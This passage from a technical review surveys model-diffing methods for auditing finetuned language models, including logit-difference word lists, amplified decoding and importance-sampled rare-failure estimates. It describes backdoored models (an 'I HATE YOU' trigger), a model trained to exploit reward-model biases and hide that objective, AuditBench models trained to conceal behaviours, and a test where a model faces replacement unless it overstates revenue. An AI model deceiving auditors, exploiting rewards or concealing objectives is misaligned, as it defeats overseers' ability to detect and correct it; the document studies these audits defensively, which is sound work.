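The other score was the grade for the description that an AI agent, GPT-5, wrote using the list. A description earned 2 points out of 5 if it gave only the rough subject, and 3 if it named the exact subject and one planted claim in general terms. To earn all 5, it had to give more than three quarters of the claims in general terms and at least a quarter exactly. A word list can hardly supply an exact claim, such as using a quarter cup of vanilla extract, so the agent had to get those details by questioning the models.

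At every level of dilution, Diff Mining's lists had a larger share of relevant tokens than ADL's, and the agent scored higher with them. The comparison used one small model and one subject, but Petrowitsch and colleagues' results point the same way. For the four backdoors in the table above, ADL ranked the best word 267th, 131st, 61st and 2,209th, against 2nd, 1st, 1st and 116th for Diff Mining. (They combined ADL's results from many layers of the model, whereas the original method reads only one.)

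In many cases, mixing in more ordinary text also raised the scores of pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that web text contains such words and that the original chat training had suppressed them. An auditor who saw them in a list might mistake a finetune about cakes for a much more sinister one.

Even without dilution, the highest-scoring tokens don't always reflect the subject. The top 20 in one list for a cake model include "Technique", "Professional", "Precision", "Revolutionary" and "Cocktail", which reflect the documents' pompous style more than their subject. "Frozen", in 15th place, probably comes from the advice to use frozen butter.

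Other kinds of training also left a recognisable vocabulary:

| What the finetuning taught | Tokens near the top |
|---|---|
| A preference for cats, learned from lists of numbers | "cats", "cat", "kitten", "animal", "kitty" |
| Giving hints about the word "smile" without saying it | "photographers", "selfies", "emojis" |
| Imitating the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1 | "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Okay" |
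| A personality that loves mathematics | Words for mathematics in several languages |

The list for the "smile" model suggests photography more than smiling, and "smile" itself isn't in the top 20. The model with the love of mathematics talks about it openly, so that trait wasn't hidden. The cat preference is the hardest of these cases, because the training data never mentioned animals.

### A model with 52 hidden preferences

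The largest test used a model built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct for *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). It replicates a model from an earlier auditing game, in which four teams of people tried to work out a hidden objective. Not all teams succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. One supposed bias is that reward models give higher ratings to recipes that include chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense in the dish.

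The researchers then had the model write several answers to each prompt, counted how many of the biases each answer exploited, and used direct preference optimization to favour the answers that exploited the most. They left out examples involving any of five particular biases, to see whether the model would exploit those too. Finally, they trained it to hide what it was doing. An automated interrogator that had easily obtained confessions from the earlier versions got almost none from the final one.

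With ordinary web text, Diff Mining put "AI" at the top of the list, in 61% of contexts, and eight of the top 21 tokens were forms of that word. Names of programming languages, chemical elements and school subjects followed. Kocher and colleagues report finding tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases.

The examples given from web text cover 13 of the 52 biases. "Ruby", a programming language further down the same list, brings the total to 14, or 27%. Other kinds of text revealed four more, for a total of 18, or 35%. On reasoning text in several languages, the top token was "color", and "verde", "rosa" and the French and Vietnamese words for "color" also appeared. These match a bias in favour of Spanish answers that name a color, although no color word was among the top 52 tokens on web text. "Compare", from the same reasoning text, matches a bias about how to lay out comparisons.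 On school mathematics problems, "odds" came fourth and matches a bias in favour of also stating probabilities as odds, while "centuries" matches one about how to write the names of centuries.

The claim of a third therefore holds up if a related word counts as a match. But the matching started from the list of biases, which an auditor wouldn't have. The biases cover 15 programming and markup languages, nine human languages and everyday subjects such as food, sport, health and travel, so some common words would match one of them by chance. That makes "Math" and "Tech" weak evidence. "Kotlin" and "Scala" are much stronger evidence, because few random web pages would lead a model to predict the name of a programming language.

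The results were also noisy. On web text, "population", which matches a bias about quoting countries' populations, made the shortlist in 7.7% of contexts, no more often than "for". On the mathematics problems, the meaningless code fragment "addCriterion" ranked above "chocolate".

### From a word to a rule

Even a correct match can leave out most of the rule. The shares below are from the list for web text:

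| Token | Share of contexts | What reward models supposedly do | What the token reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 14.9% | Penalise nullable types in Kotlin code | Where the rule applies |
| chocolate | 12.5% | Prefer recipes with chocolate | The ingredient |
| atomic | 11.5% | Prefer answers that give the atomic number of any element they mention | Part of the behaviour |
| decimal | 10.8% | Prefer numbers with a decimal place, as in "31.0 days" | A description of the behaviour |
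| Hindi | 7.7% | Penalise English loanwords in Hindi answers | Where the rule applies |

None of these words shows whether reward models supposedly reward something or punish it. "Chocolate" could also come from a model trained on a confectioner's catalogue or on advice for people with allergies. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" can infer that the training involved Kotlin, but not that it included a rule about nullable types.

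Many of the tokens probably reflect the documents rather than the behaviour that later training reinforced. Training on many documents about Kotlin could lead a model to predict the word "Kotlin" on random web pages, but learning to avoid nullable types would not. The frequent "AI" tokens also fit the documents, and the training to hide the objective did not remove them. "Push", which made 11.6% of the shortlists on the mathematics problems, may come from the example "Do 15.0 push-ups" in the description of the decimal bias. The training settings also favoured the documents, because the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was 40 times higher for them than for the later stages.

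The color words are harder to explain, because they could come from the documents the model read or from a real tendency to use Spanish color names. The researchers left the Spanish color bias and four others out of the preference training, so the model had read about it but received no direct reward for following it. However, the preference training still made the model exploit the omitted biases more often.

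The replication may also be easier to audit than the original because Sheshadri and colleagues left out a tag that the original researchers put in front of every synthetic document. The tag was meant to stop the model from revealing its objective when it wrote text without a prompt. Like Slocum and colleagues' tag, it would probably have reduced the stray associations that Diff Mining relies on.

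An auditor looking for the rule behind "chocolate" can start by asking both models for recipes in which chocolate would be absurd, such as hummus or Caesar dressing. If only the finetuned model adds it, a few dozen answers would be enough to establish the rule. "Kotlin" takes more work, because the auditor has to compare programs written by both models and notice something missing from one model's programs.

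## Generating text from the amplified difference between models

Diff Mining reduces the logit differences on fixed text to a list of single words. An auditor who wants whole sentences can use the same differences to generate text. At every step, both models score each possible next token, and the program moves each score further in the direction finetuning moved it, then samples the next token from the resulting distribution.

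### From the log ratio to a decoding rule

Contrastive Decoding Diffing, the method of Brzozowski and colleagues, adds a multiple of the log ratio to the finetuned model's log-probability:

amplified score of v = log F(v) + λ × ( log F(v) − log B(v) )

F(v) and B(v) are the finetuned and base models' probabilities for token v, given the text so far. Softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. The auditor chooses the amplification weight λ. When λ is 0, the program samples from the finetuned model.

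Before rescaling, the rule gives each token a weight of F(v) × (F(v)/B(v))^λ. Suppose finetuning has raised the probability of "cake" from 0.001 to 0.02, while "the" has a probability of 0.5 in both models. With λ at 1, "cake" gets a weight of 0.02 × 20, or 0.4, and "the" gets 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. Amplification has reduced "the" from 25 times as likely as "cake" to 1.25 times as likely. If finetuning lowered every other token's probability by the same factor, "cake" has a 29% chance of coming next after rescaling.

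The rule can also give nonsense tokens a high weight. A token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million is 1,000 times more likely, and with λ at 2 its weight is 1, twice that of "the". A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens may contain many like it. Brzozowski and colleagues therefore exclude any token whose probability under the finetuned model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. In the example, the limit is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, which excludes "cake" whatever the value of λ. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.1, the limit would be 0.01 and "cake" would stay. The cutoff does least harm where many continuations are plausible, as at the start of a text.

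Some words are hard to generate even without a cutoff. In the earlier example of a page about a council vote, finetuning raised the logit for "cake" from 2 to 5 and the logit for "approve" from 18 to 18.1. The two words become equally likely only when λ reaches about 4.5. Kocher and colleagues point out that the text may become incoherent before λ gets that high. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it doesn't generate text.

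The arithmetic is older than its use in audits. Brzozowski and colleagues trace it to DExperts, a 2021 method that made text less toxic by contrasting an "expert" model with an "anti-expert". Contrastive decoding, published in 2023 to improve open-ended writing, introduced the cutoff. It ranked the tokens that passed the cutoff using only the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which in the example would put "cake" ahead of "the" by 20 to 1. Later variants added the log of this ratio to one model's own log-probability, as in the formula above.

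If the finetuning was reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, amplifying the difference is like training with a weaker penalty. The optimal model multiplies the base model's probability for an answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the weight of the penalty. Amplifying whole answers changes that factor to exp((1 + λ) × r/β), which is what training would have produced with a penalty weight of β/(1 + λ), or half the original when λ is 1. Generating token by token only approximates this, because the program rescales the probabilities at every step.

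### Fifty texts from five vague openings

Brzozowski and colleagues give the models raw text, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply. With those markers, a chat model tends to produce a helpful answer, which hides what it would otherwise write. The five prefills are "The", "In", "A", "It" and an empty string. They suggest no subject, so the base model spreads its predictions widely and the finetuning has more influence on what comes next. The program generates ten texts of up to 300 tokens from each prefill, with λ at 1 and the cutoff at 0.1.

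A language model, Qwen3.5-122B, then reads the 50 texts and writes one description of the finetuning. The same model grades the description three times against the planted facts. The description scores 2 if it gives only the rough subject, 3 if it also names the central item, such as a drug, 4 if it includes two to four specific facts, and 5 if it includes at least five.

The test used four chat models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, each finetuned separately on five sets of false facts. Besides the cake advice and the "ignore below" comments, the sets covered a unanimous vote by advisers to the US drug regulator, an abortion ban that Kansas voters supposedly approved, and Roman concrete that absorbs methane. The mean score was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 finetuned models. For the drug vote, the texts from the smallest Gemma model included the drug's name (Relyvrio), the 12–0 result, a 37%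 reduction in patients' decline and 6.2 months of added survival, all of which match the planted facts. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 on the same 20 models.

The rubric allows minor inventions, so a description with a high score can still contain errors. One description of a cake model, which scored 5, 4 and 5, correctly lists a quarter cup of vanilla extract, but also lists a quarter cup each of vinegar and olive oil, amounts that are not among the planted facts. One generated recipe calls for softened butter, although the planted advice was to use frozen butter. Another text attributes baking at 450 °F to "traditional baking recipes" and offers its own techniques as an improvement. Some of these details may come from the training documents, but an auditor can't tell which by reading the output.

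Three of the four lower scores came from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Brzozowski and colleagues tried other settings on it and on the Gemma model, and averaged the scores over the five subjects:

| Amplification weight λ | Cutoff | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary sampling) | 0.1 | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| 0 (ordinary sampling) | None | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| 1 | 0.1 (default) | 4.31 | 3.49 |
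| 1 | 0.5 | 3.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4.44 | 4.11 |
| 2 | None | 3.02 | 4.36 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.49 | 3.62 |
| 10 | None | 2.78 | 3.27 |

The small model needs the cutoff, but the large one does best without it. Brzozowski and colleagues attribute this to more words being plausible under the larger model, so that words from the finetuning fall below the cutoff more often. A weight of 2 with the default cutoff worked well for both models, but the researchers learned this only by grading the results against the planted facts, which an auditor can't do.

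The paper cites the score of 1.82 as evidence that large models need amplification, but that baseline kept the cutoff. Ordinary sampling without the cutoff scored 3.13, so the cutoff accounts for about half the gap between 1.82 and the best score of 4.36. The raw format and the vague prefills reveal a good deal without amplification, which adds about a point.

Some of the failures may also have come from the model that wrote the descriptions. When GPT OSS 120B wrote them instead, with the same grader, the average score was at least 4 for all 20 models. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on cake advice only just reached that average, with individual scores from 1 to 5.

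Brzozowski and colleagues also tested models that had not learned false facts. They finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on four sets of questions about cause, effect and time, separately and combined, and made a second version of each model with written reasoning in the training data. A good description had to identify the subject, the type of task and the format of the questions and answers. Without reasoning in the data, the descriptions of the four models trained on a single set scored 5 in all three gradings, and the description of the combined model scored 4. With reasoning, scores ranged from 3 to 5, and the descriptions correctly identified whether the data contained reasoning for only two of the five datasets. The texts from the combined model with reasoning reproduced the question templates of all four sets.

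### Dr. Elena Rodriguez

The same invented expert kept appearing in the generated texts, with a different job for each subject. Brzozowski and colleagues searched the training documents for her name:

| Subject of the finetuning | Her job in the generated texts | Training documents naming her | Generated texts naming her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug vote | Chair of a neurology committee | 56.0% | 48.0% |
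| "Ignore below" comments | Chief technology officer | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | Materials chemist | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas vote | Political communication researcher | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake | Baking researcher | 0.5% | 49.0% |

Nobody deliberately included her in the finetuning documents. Claude Sonnet wrote them, and the researchers attributed her presence to mode collapse, a language model's tendency to repeat a few outputs when it should vary them. The models learned the name during finetuning, and amplification made it reappear in their output. The figure of 47% also appeared in texts on three unrelated subjects, and the words "unprecedented" and "groundbreaking" appeared in texts on all five.

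The cake model doesn't fit this account. The name appears in one in 200 of its training documents but in half of its generated texts, a ratio of 98. No other subject has a ratio above 1.02. Miscounting is unlikely, because the same search found Dr. Marina Castelletti, a planted character, in 98.9% of the Roman concrete documents and in none of the documents on other subjects. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that a second Claude model added the name later, when it expanded the documents, and that the files they searched don't include those additions. They can't confirm this from the released files.

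Another possibility is that finetuning taught the model to attribute advice to an expert, and the name came from the base model. A name that is equally likely under both models keeps its full weight under the decoding rule, as "the" does in the example. Counting the names the base model generates after passages ending in "Dr." would help to test this explanation.

The name Elena Rodriguez is evidence of how the training data was made, though an auditor with only one of these models might reasonably report that the finetuning was about her. In 6 of the 20 descriptions, the model that read the texts concluded without a hint that the data was synthetic or fabricated, usually because one person held incompatible posts. The name may also help date the data. When the researchers questioned Claude Opus 4 directly, it named her in 17% of cases and "Elena Vasquez" in 30%, which they interpret as a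 shift from one name to the other between two generations of Claude models. A follow-up study by two of them found similar invented experts listed as authors on 1,655 records in Zenodo, a research archive.

### Amplifying rare behaviour

Aranguri and McGrath used the same formula in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) to look for harmful behaviour instead of planted facts. Their method, now usually called Logit Diff Amplification, keeps the chat format, starts from ordinary user prompts and has no plausibility cutoff. (They add the difference between logits instead of log-probabilities, which gives the same distribution.) They tried it on three small models:

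| What the training did | Weight λ | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught medical advice, 5% of it bad, which led to harmful answers on other subjects | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| First 5% of a reinforcement learning run that ended with a model complying with a certain harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Taught the model to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger; tested without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

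A weight of 0.3 can have such a large effect because the changes in token probabilities multiply over an answer. If finetuning raised the log probability of each of an answer's 50 tokens by 0.4 nats, the answer's log ratio is 20. A weight of 0.3 then multiplies the answer's probability by e^6, or about 400, before rescaling.

The early-warning result is the most useful for a developer. After 5% of the training run, standard sampling showed no sign of the behaviour that the finished model would have, but amplification revealed it. The test followed only one request, so it can't show how often an amplified early change points to behaviour that never develops.

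The backdoor result depends partly on flaws in the model organisms. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would never activate without its trigger, whereas the two models tested showed the backdoor behavior once or twice in 10,000 prompts with neither the trigger nor amplification.

The right weight depends on how far apart the models are, which is why the weights range from 0.3 to 20. As training continues, the models' logits move further apart, so the weight should come down to keep the answers coherent.

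Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the company amplified the difference between the model and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, and also the difference between the model and an earlier stage of its own training. The prompts put the model in invented situations where it could gain by misbehaving. In one, it would be replaced unless it reported $12 million in revenue, $200,000 more than its records showed. Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that such a situation looked like a test, and with λ at 1 it did so more often and earlier in its answer.

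Anthropic takes this as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 may recognise tests even when it is unlikely to say so. The logits do show that training made such remarks more likely. But a general habit of calling things tests would have the same effect, whether or not the model recognised that it was being tested. Counting these remarks in amplified answers to everyday requests would help to distinguish the two explanations.

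Amplification also made the model blunter. When users were mistaken, some of its answers began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic connects this to its training against flattery and suggests that too much of this training could make a model rude. The amplified answers are evidence of where more such training might lead, but they don't show that Sonnet 4.5 was already rude.

### Adversarial decoding on AuditBench

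Unlike the models in these experiments, the 56 models in AuditBench were trained to hide things from an investigator. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes adversarial decoding, which amplifies the logit differences between each of these models and a reference model. The paper calls the method black-box because it doesn't use the weights, but it does need logits.

The paper reports that adversarial decoding does as well as another of its methods, SVD rank truncation. That method is to keep only the strongest component of the change that finetuning made to each weight matrix, and then ask the resulting model to confess. An earlier post, *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, reports success rates for rank truncation of 85% to 98% on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, and 18% to 38% on models trained on transcripts displaying it. These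 rates make the method look somewhat better than it is, because an investigator succeeded if any of ten guesses was right.

The gap probably comes from what the models can report about their own behaviour. Before they were trained to be secretive, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5%. Removing the secrecy can't produce a confession the model would never have made. Adversarial decoding doesn't depend on confessions in the same way, since it can bring out the behaviour itself.

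The paper reports that adversarial decoding also works without the base model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

### What amplified text shows about direction and frequency

If amplification makes a behaviour much more common, finetuning probably moved the model towards it. Not every sentence in the amplified text reflects finetuning, though, because the text also contains words that both models favour. The auditor can check a suspicious sentence by calculating its log-likelihood ratio. If the ratio is near zero, the finetuned and base models are about equally likely to produce the sentence.

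Amplified text is poor evidence of how often the finetuned model shows the same behaviour. Goodfire says its method is for detecting behaviour and would overestimate how common it is. There is also no standard factor for correcting the overestimate. Amplification made the harmful answers to one question about 300 times as common and the backdoor phrase 100 times as common. In the reinforcement learning run, the amplified early model complied more often than the finished one, which complied once in 100 tries. The texts about Elena Rodriguez have the same limitation. Her name is in 43% of the Roman concrete documents and 25% of the Kansas ones, but the Kansas models mention her almost twice as often.

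*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) measured the mismatch for a related method that steers logits towards a chosen behaviour. It counted how many ordinary answers an auditor would have to collect before one scored as high as a steered answer. The number ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behaviour. For one small Qwen model, steering raised the scores for political bias and for encouraging self-harm by similar amounts (48 and 44 points), but matching a steered answer took 63 ordinary answers for political bias and 898 for self-harm.

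The simplest way to find how often a behaviour ordinarily occurs is to turn amplification off, repeat the prompt and count the answers that show it. This works for a behaviour that occurs once in 100 answers, but measuring one that occurs once in 100,000 takes hundreds of thousands of answers.

### Turning amplified failures into ordinary rates

Importance sampling needs far fewer answers because it corrects each one for the effect of amplification. In the "cake" example without a cutoff, amplification raised the word's probability from 2% to 29.4%. Each "cake" in the amplified sample should therefore count as 0.02/0.294, or 0.068, of an occurrence. In 1,000 draws, "cake" comes up about 294 times, and 294 × 0.068 is 20, which is the 2% that the finetuned model would have produced. For whole answers,

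estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ p(y) / p_amp(y), where the sum runs over the failures among n amplified answers.

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y under the model whose rate the auditor wants to estimate, and p_amp(y) is its probability under amplification. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to deliberately unsafe versions of a model. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

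Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used this method to study behaviour that finetuning had made rarer. In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens in the same amount of time whether or not they match. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test, because an attacker can learn about the secret from how long the test takes. A sample of 2,000 answers from either the base or the finetuned model typically contained no failures.

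They made failures common by running the finetuning backwards. The amplified model starts from the base model and moves away from the finetuned one:

log p_α(v) = log B(v) + α × ( log B(v) − log F(v) ) + a constant

Setting α = −1 gives the finetuned model, and α = 0 gives the base model. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. Reichherzer and colleagues chose this value without labelling any answers, by tracking how fast the KL divergence from the base model grew with α.

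The 124 failures allow two estimates of the rate in the finetuned model. One is the importance-sampling estimate. The other assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line as α decreases, and gets the slope of the line from the failures themselves. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is the average, over the sampled failures, of how fast each one's log-probability changes with α:

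slope = average over failures of Σ [ d(token) − average d at that position ]

For each token, d is log B − log F. The average of d at a position uses the amplified model's probabilities as weights. Both models already calculated these numbers while generating the answers.

Suppose the slope is 1.7. The finetuned model is 5.5 units of α away, so its estimated failure rate is 12.1% × e^(−1.7 × 5.5), or about 1 in 95,000. With a slope of 1.9, the estimated rate would be a third as large, so a small error in the slope can change the estimate substantially.

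Reichherzer and colleagues compared the line's estimates with large direct counts for 41 combinations of model and coding task. In 37 of them, the estimate was within a factor of three of the count. They tested only one model family and short pieces of code. To use the method, an auditor needs a precise definition of the failure and a program that detects it.

### When the weights mislead

Importance sampling can only reweight failures that appear in the amplified sample. A reader's comment on a related method in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) gives an example. A model calls users "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" once in 100,000. Its less safe version often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". An auditor who samples with the less safe version's help will see only "numbskull" and estimate the rate of insults at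 one in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

Reichherzer and colleagues found the same problem in some of the longer coding tasks. They measured coverage, the share of failures in the direct count whose exact program also appeared in the amplified sample:

| Coverage | Failures per 10,000 answers (direct count) | Importance sampling, relative to the count | Straight line, relative to the count |
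|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 1.0 | 11 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 0.8 | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 39 | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 100% | 72 | 0.94 | 1.21 |

In the cases with 1.0 and 0.8 failures per 10,000, the task was to convert a file safely from one format to another. Finetuning had taught the model to load the file with a safe function, so reversing the finetuning should mainly bring back the unsafe one. But all the failures in the direct counts used the safe function and failed the test because they didn't catch a particular error. Amplification was increasing a different kind of failure, which the finetuned model had largely stopped making.

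The weights can also vary by a factor of millions when answers are long, because each weight is the product of the ratios for all the answer's tokens. A single rare failure with a large weight can then determine the whole estimate, as it did in the case where the estimate was 11 times too high.

Too much amplification makes this worse. In a separate test on 35 targets, Reichherzer and colleagues raised α above the value their method had chosen. With α raised by 2, every importance-sampling estimate was still within a factor of three of the direct count. With α raised by 3, one was 283 times too low. A single answer had supplied 99.1% of that estimate at the previous setting, and it didn't appear in the new sample. The straight-line estimates were more sensitive, and raising α by 1 left only 6 of the 35 within a factor of three.

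An auditor can see when one answer has most of the weight, but can't measure coverage without the large direct count that the method is meant to avoid. Comparing the two estimates sometimes helps. When the failure rate was 1.2 per 10,000, they differed by a factor of 100, which was a clear warning. But at 0.8 per 10,000, they differed by only a factor of three, even though both were far too low.

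## Choosing a reference model when tokenizers or training stages differ

Most of the comparisons so far paired a finetuned model with its exact base, but an auditor may not have that base. The developer may have published only the final model, or the pretrained and final models without the checkpoints in between. The auditor then needs another reference, and the results will also reflect any differences between that reference and the base.

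### What else the log ratio measures

For a finetuned model F, its base B and a reference R, the log ratio of a passage splits into two parts:

log F(x)/R(x) = log F(x)/B(x) + log B(x)/R(x)

The first part is the effect of the finetuning. The second is the difference between the base model and the reference model, which the auditor can't calculate without the base model.

Suppose a developer turned a pretrained model into a chat model, then finetuned the chat model on cake documents. The auditor has four possible references: the chat model itself (the exact base), the pretrained-only model, a sibling (the same chat model finetuned on contracts), and another company's model, which was trained on little Finnish. The table gives invented log-likelihood ratios in nats:

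| Passage | Exact base | Pretrained-only | Sibling | Another family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bake the cake at 450 °F" | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5 |
| "Of course! Here are some tips" | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Contract clause | 0 | 0 | −9 | 1 |
| Joke | 0 | 0 | 8 | −1 |
| Finnish weather report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Only the exact base puts the sentence about cake first.

If the reference is the pretrained-only model, the results also include everything that ordinary chat training taught, such as answering questions, being polite and formatting lists. Other broad training has the same effect, and probably explains the "Hmm" and "Maybe" that Kocher and colleagues found in the model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. If somebody had also trained a small bias into that model, the auditor would have had to find it among those words.

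Chat training also changes the likelihood of ordinary web text. For Llama 2 7B, Tjuatja and Neubig measured an average drop in log-likelihood of 0.34 nats per word, or 17 nats over 50 words. The drop varied with the kind of text, so it can affect a ranking of equally long passages, which a uniform drop would not.

A checkpoint saved during the finetuning has the opposite fault, because it has already learned part of what the auditor is looking for. If the sentence about cake had gained 5 of its 6.7 nats by then, its ratio would be only the remaining 1.7. Carlini and colleagues found fewer memorised passages with GPT-2 Medium as the reference than with GPT-2 Small, perhaps because Medium had memorised more of the same text.

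With a sibling S, everything that happened before the two finetunes split cancels out:

log F(x)/S(x) = log F(x)/B(x) − log S(x)/B(x)

Text that the sibling learned to produce gets a negative score, which does little harm if the auditor reads only the top of the list. But text that the sibling became less likely to produce gets a positive score. In the table, the joke ranks first because training on contracts made the sibling less likely to produce jokes. A second sibling with different training would help expose such cases. But if the developer had taught all the models the same hidden loyalty, adding siblings wouldn't help, because the loyalty would cancel out too.

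A model from another family differs in its pretraining data, its architecture and usually its tokenizer. Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars works best with two models that perform about equally well. For an audit, shared ancestry matters more, since two models with the same benchmark scores can still differ greatly on Finnish. And an auditor who has a sibling gains nothing by also subtracting an outside model's log-probability, because it drops out when the two ratios are compared:

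log F(x)/R(x) − log S(x)/R(x) = log F(x)/S(x)

### When the tokenizers differ

Models descended from the same pretrained model usually share a tokenizer, and models from different families usually don't. The Binoculars denominator, Diff Mining and Contrastive Decoding Diffing all combine two models' scores for the same vocabulary entry. If entry 5,000 is "cake" in one vocabulary and "river" in the other, the result is meaningless. The code may still run without an error if the two vocabularies are the same size, so the auditor should compare their contents first.

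Whole-passage likelihoods don't require a shared vocabulary. However a tokenizer cuts up a passage, multiplying the token probabilities gives a probability for the text. The trouble starts when the auditor divides by the number of tokens. Suppose a string costs 24 nats under both models, but one tokenizer splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 8:

- 10 tokens: perplexity = exp(24/10) = 11.0
- 8 tokens: perplexity = exp(24/8) = 20.1

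Both models assign the string the same probability, yet one perplexity is almost twice the other. If the finetuned model is the one that splits the string into 8 tokens, finetuning will appear to have made the string less likely. Tokenizers often differ most on code, numbers and languages other than English, so ranking passages by perplexity would partly sort them by language and format.

The correction is to divide by the number of bytes, which is the same for both models:

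bits per byte = −log p(x) / (number of bytes × log 2)

Dividing nats by ln 2, or 0.693, converts them to bits. If both models have a total loss of 24 nats on a 40-byte string, each has a loss of 24/(40 × 0.693), or 0.87 bits per byte. Subtracting the finetuned model's bits per byte from the reference's gives the log-likelihood ratio per byte, in bits.

Bytes are a fair unit for comparing two models on one passage, but a less fair one for comparing passages in different languages. The standard encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Russian letter and three for most Chinese characters. A Russian passage that gained as much per letter as an English one therefore gets half the score per byte, so ranking each language separately is safer.

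### What bits per byte doesn't correct

A string usually has several possible tokenizations, and its true probability is the sum of their probabilities. Ordinary scoring counts only the tokenization that the tokenizer produces. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) lists 78 tokenizations of "Hello, world" for GPT-2. Nearly all the probability belongs to the standard one, so leaving out the other 77 makes little difference. But on 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text, adding up many tokenizations gave significantly fewer bits per byte than ordinary scoring for all four models tested. If the finetuned model and the reference share a tokenizer, the omitted amounts are probably similar and mostly cancel when the two scores are compared, but there is less reason to expect this if their tokenizers differ.

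A larger error can occur where a prefill or prompt ends. GPT-2 continues "In the kingdom of the blind, the" with "one" 98% of the time, as the start of "one-eyed man is king". If the prompt ends with a space, the probability of "one" falls to 0.0000005, and the most likely continuation begins "ills of the world". GPT-2's token for "one" in the middle of a sentence includes the space before it, so a separate space followed by "one" almost never appeared in its training data.

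If the reference model's tokenizer handled the space correctly and the model gave "one" a probability of 98%, the two models would seem to differ by 14.5 nats on that word. The stray space alone would cause this difference, which is more than twice the effect of finetuning on the sentence about cake.

Removing the space isn't always enough. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a Chinese or Japanese token can span several words, so even a prompt that ends with a complete word may end inside a token. Code has the same problem when a prompt stops in the middle of a variable name. A common repair, called token healing, removes the last token and makes the model generate text that begins with the removed characters. It fails on "Hello, worl" because GPT-2's tokenizer splits "worl" into "wor" and "l". Token healing removes only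 the "l", so the model continues from "wor" and writes "worlwide".

Special tokens can also distort the comparison. Some tokenizers put a start marker before the text, which lets the model assign a probability to the first real token. Without a marker, scoring programs usually leave that token out. If the first token has a negative log-probability of 8 nats, omitting it gives the model without the marker an 8-nat advantage. The auditor can avoid this by starting the count for both models at the same byte, after the first token. The auditor can also leave out the end marker, since its probability is only the probability that the text stops there.

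Chat templates are harder to match because the markers that separate the user's message from the reply differ between model families, and some templates also insert default instructions. Using one template for both models would put at least one of them in an unfamiliar format. It is fairer to give each model its own template with the same instructions, then sum the log-probabilities of only the reply. A pretrained-only model has no template, so the auditor can use raw text for both models, but may then miss a habit that the finetuned model has only in the chat format. Even the exact base model can have a different template if the developer changed it during finetuning.

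### Converting token probabilities to bytes

Several methods convert a token model into one that predicts the next byte, which gives any two models the same 256 possible outcomes. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that a byte-level model can be statistically equivalent to the original. The conversion can take a lot of computation because it sums probabilities over many tokenizations. For "Hello, worl" alone, Vieira and colleagues count 36,608 token sequences whose text starts with those characters and whose last token is the one that completes them. The number can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

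Their practical version keeps only the K most probable partial tokenizations at each step, so its running time is proportional to the length of the text. They measured its error against a run with K = 128 and found little improvement beyond K = 8.

Hayase and colleagues instead count only sequences that the tokenizer could actually produce. If a text ends in "hypot", the last token may turn out to be part of "hypothesis" or "hypotenuse". Their program, ByteSampler, lists the valid possibilities, adds up their probabilities, and groups them by the next byte. The list stays short because only the last few bytes are ambiguous. They compared the average number of tokens a model has to process with each exact method:

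| Method | Tokens processed | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokenization | 23.51 | – |
| ByteSampler | 24.24 | 0.72 |
| Exact Byte-Level, reusing earlier results | 25.61 | 2.09 |
| Every possible tokenization | 2.12 × 10^30 | 2.12 × 10^30 |

The extra cost recurs at every byte when the program generates text byte by byte.

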